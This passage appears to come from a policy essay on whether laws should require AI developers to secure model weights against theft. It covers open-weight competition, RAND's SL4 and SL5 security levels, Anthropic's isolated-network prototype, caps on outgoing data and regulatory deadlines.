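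A mandate in one country would address only part of that worry, because it would not bind Chinese developers. Several of them publish their weights anyway, which gives sceptics a better argument. Even perfect security protects very little if anyone can download a model that is almost as good. According to rud.is, GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, is as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, stealing Mythos 5 is less worthwhile.

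According to most evidence, the best downloadable models are some months behind the best closed ones. If the gap is six months, perfect security would keep the most dangerous model under its developer's sole control for six months. Anthropic tried to use such a period when it gave Mythos 5 to selected organisations so that they could secure critical software before others had the same abilities. A theft on the first day would have ended that head start. Companies also hold models that they don't release. The August report describes "Model 2", which Anthropic rates as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and keeps for its own use.

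The open-weight argument is therefore a reason to limit how long strict duties last. The EU Code already exempts a model once anyone can download one at least as capable. The availability of open models also makes slow theft less worrying. Under RAND's SL4 cap, a thief who needs a tenth of the file would take two years to get it out, and by then the stolen model would probably be worse than a free one.

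The other common objection is that fixed rules slow companies down. The lower levels would do so very little, since security keys and an inventory of copies barely affect a researcher's daily work. The upper levels do slow companies down, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much.

### Could a mandate get a firm to the top levels?

Staff are the cheaper part of meeting RAND's SL4, which calls for a security team of about 100. If each member costs $500,000 a year, the team costs $50 million a year. That is 10 percent of revenue for the smallest developer that the state laws count as large, and 0.25 percent for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

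Lost work probably costs more. Anthropic has begun to measure it by building a small prototype of its key systems under extreme security, including networks with no outside connection. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives May 15, 2026, as the first target date for an inventory of components and costs. That month the company moved the date to September 30 because it wanted the engineers to work on more ordinary improvements. It also said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

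By October, Anthropic was more optimistic. It had built the prototype, begun using some of the controls, and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had largely set aside physical security. It aims to complete a strong majority of the items in its broader programme of ordinary improvements by July 1, 2027. It describes such goals as public targets on which it will grade itself, not as hard commitments.

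A well-funded company seeking this level of security is thus still at the prototype stage. SL5 is further off. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, considers it impossible at present.

AI companies' business model is another obstacle, because serving many users means sending out a lot of data. For a model of 1 terabyte, RAND's SL4 cap would allow about 50 gigabytes of outgoing data a year, or 8.3 billion words at six bytes a word. At an average of 300 words, that is enough for about 28 million answers. A chatbot that gives 100 million people one answer a day would use it up in under seven hours.

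A developer could meet that cap for a model that only its own researchers use, but not for one that it sells to the public. The public model would need an exception for its answers, and a thief would try to hide weights in them. Software that checks whether each answer really came from the model could narrow the exception. Anthropic has built a prototype that does this on live traffic, mainly to detect tampering with the model.

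That suggests a strict mandate could start with the models that companies keep for internal use. These include some of their most capable models, and tight limits would do the least damage there because the models have few users and need to send out little data. The state laws' clause on "unreleased" weights covers these models however it is interpreted, but it doesn't require anything specific for them.

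A law that simply ordered developers to reach SL5 next year would fail, because nobody sells the equipment they would need. Chip makers still have to finish developing confidential computing, and someone has to build the secure sites. Companies can check a job applicant's references, but only a government can check the applicant's name against its files on foreign agents. A mandate alone could probably get most developers to a solid SL3, and partway to SL4 for internal models, but going further would also take government help.

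A mandate could still set dates for intermediate steps, such as a full inventory of copies, then isolated networks for internal models, then hardware limits on outgoing data. Anthropic's list of goals already looks similar. If the law bound companies to their own dates, they would choose dates that are easy to meet. A regulator could set the dates instead, as CISA does for software patches, but it would need engineers who can tell whether a project is late because it is hard or because the company neglected it.
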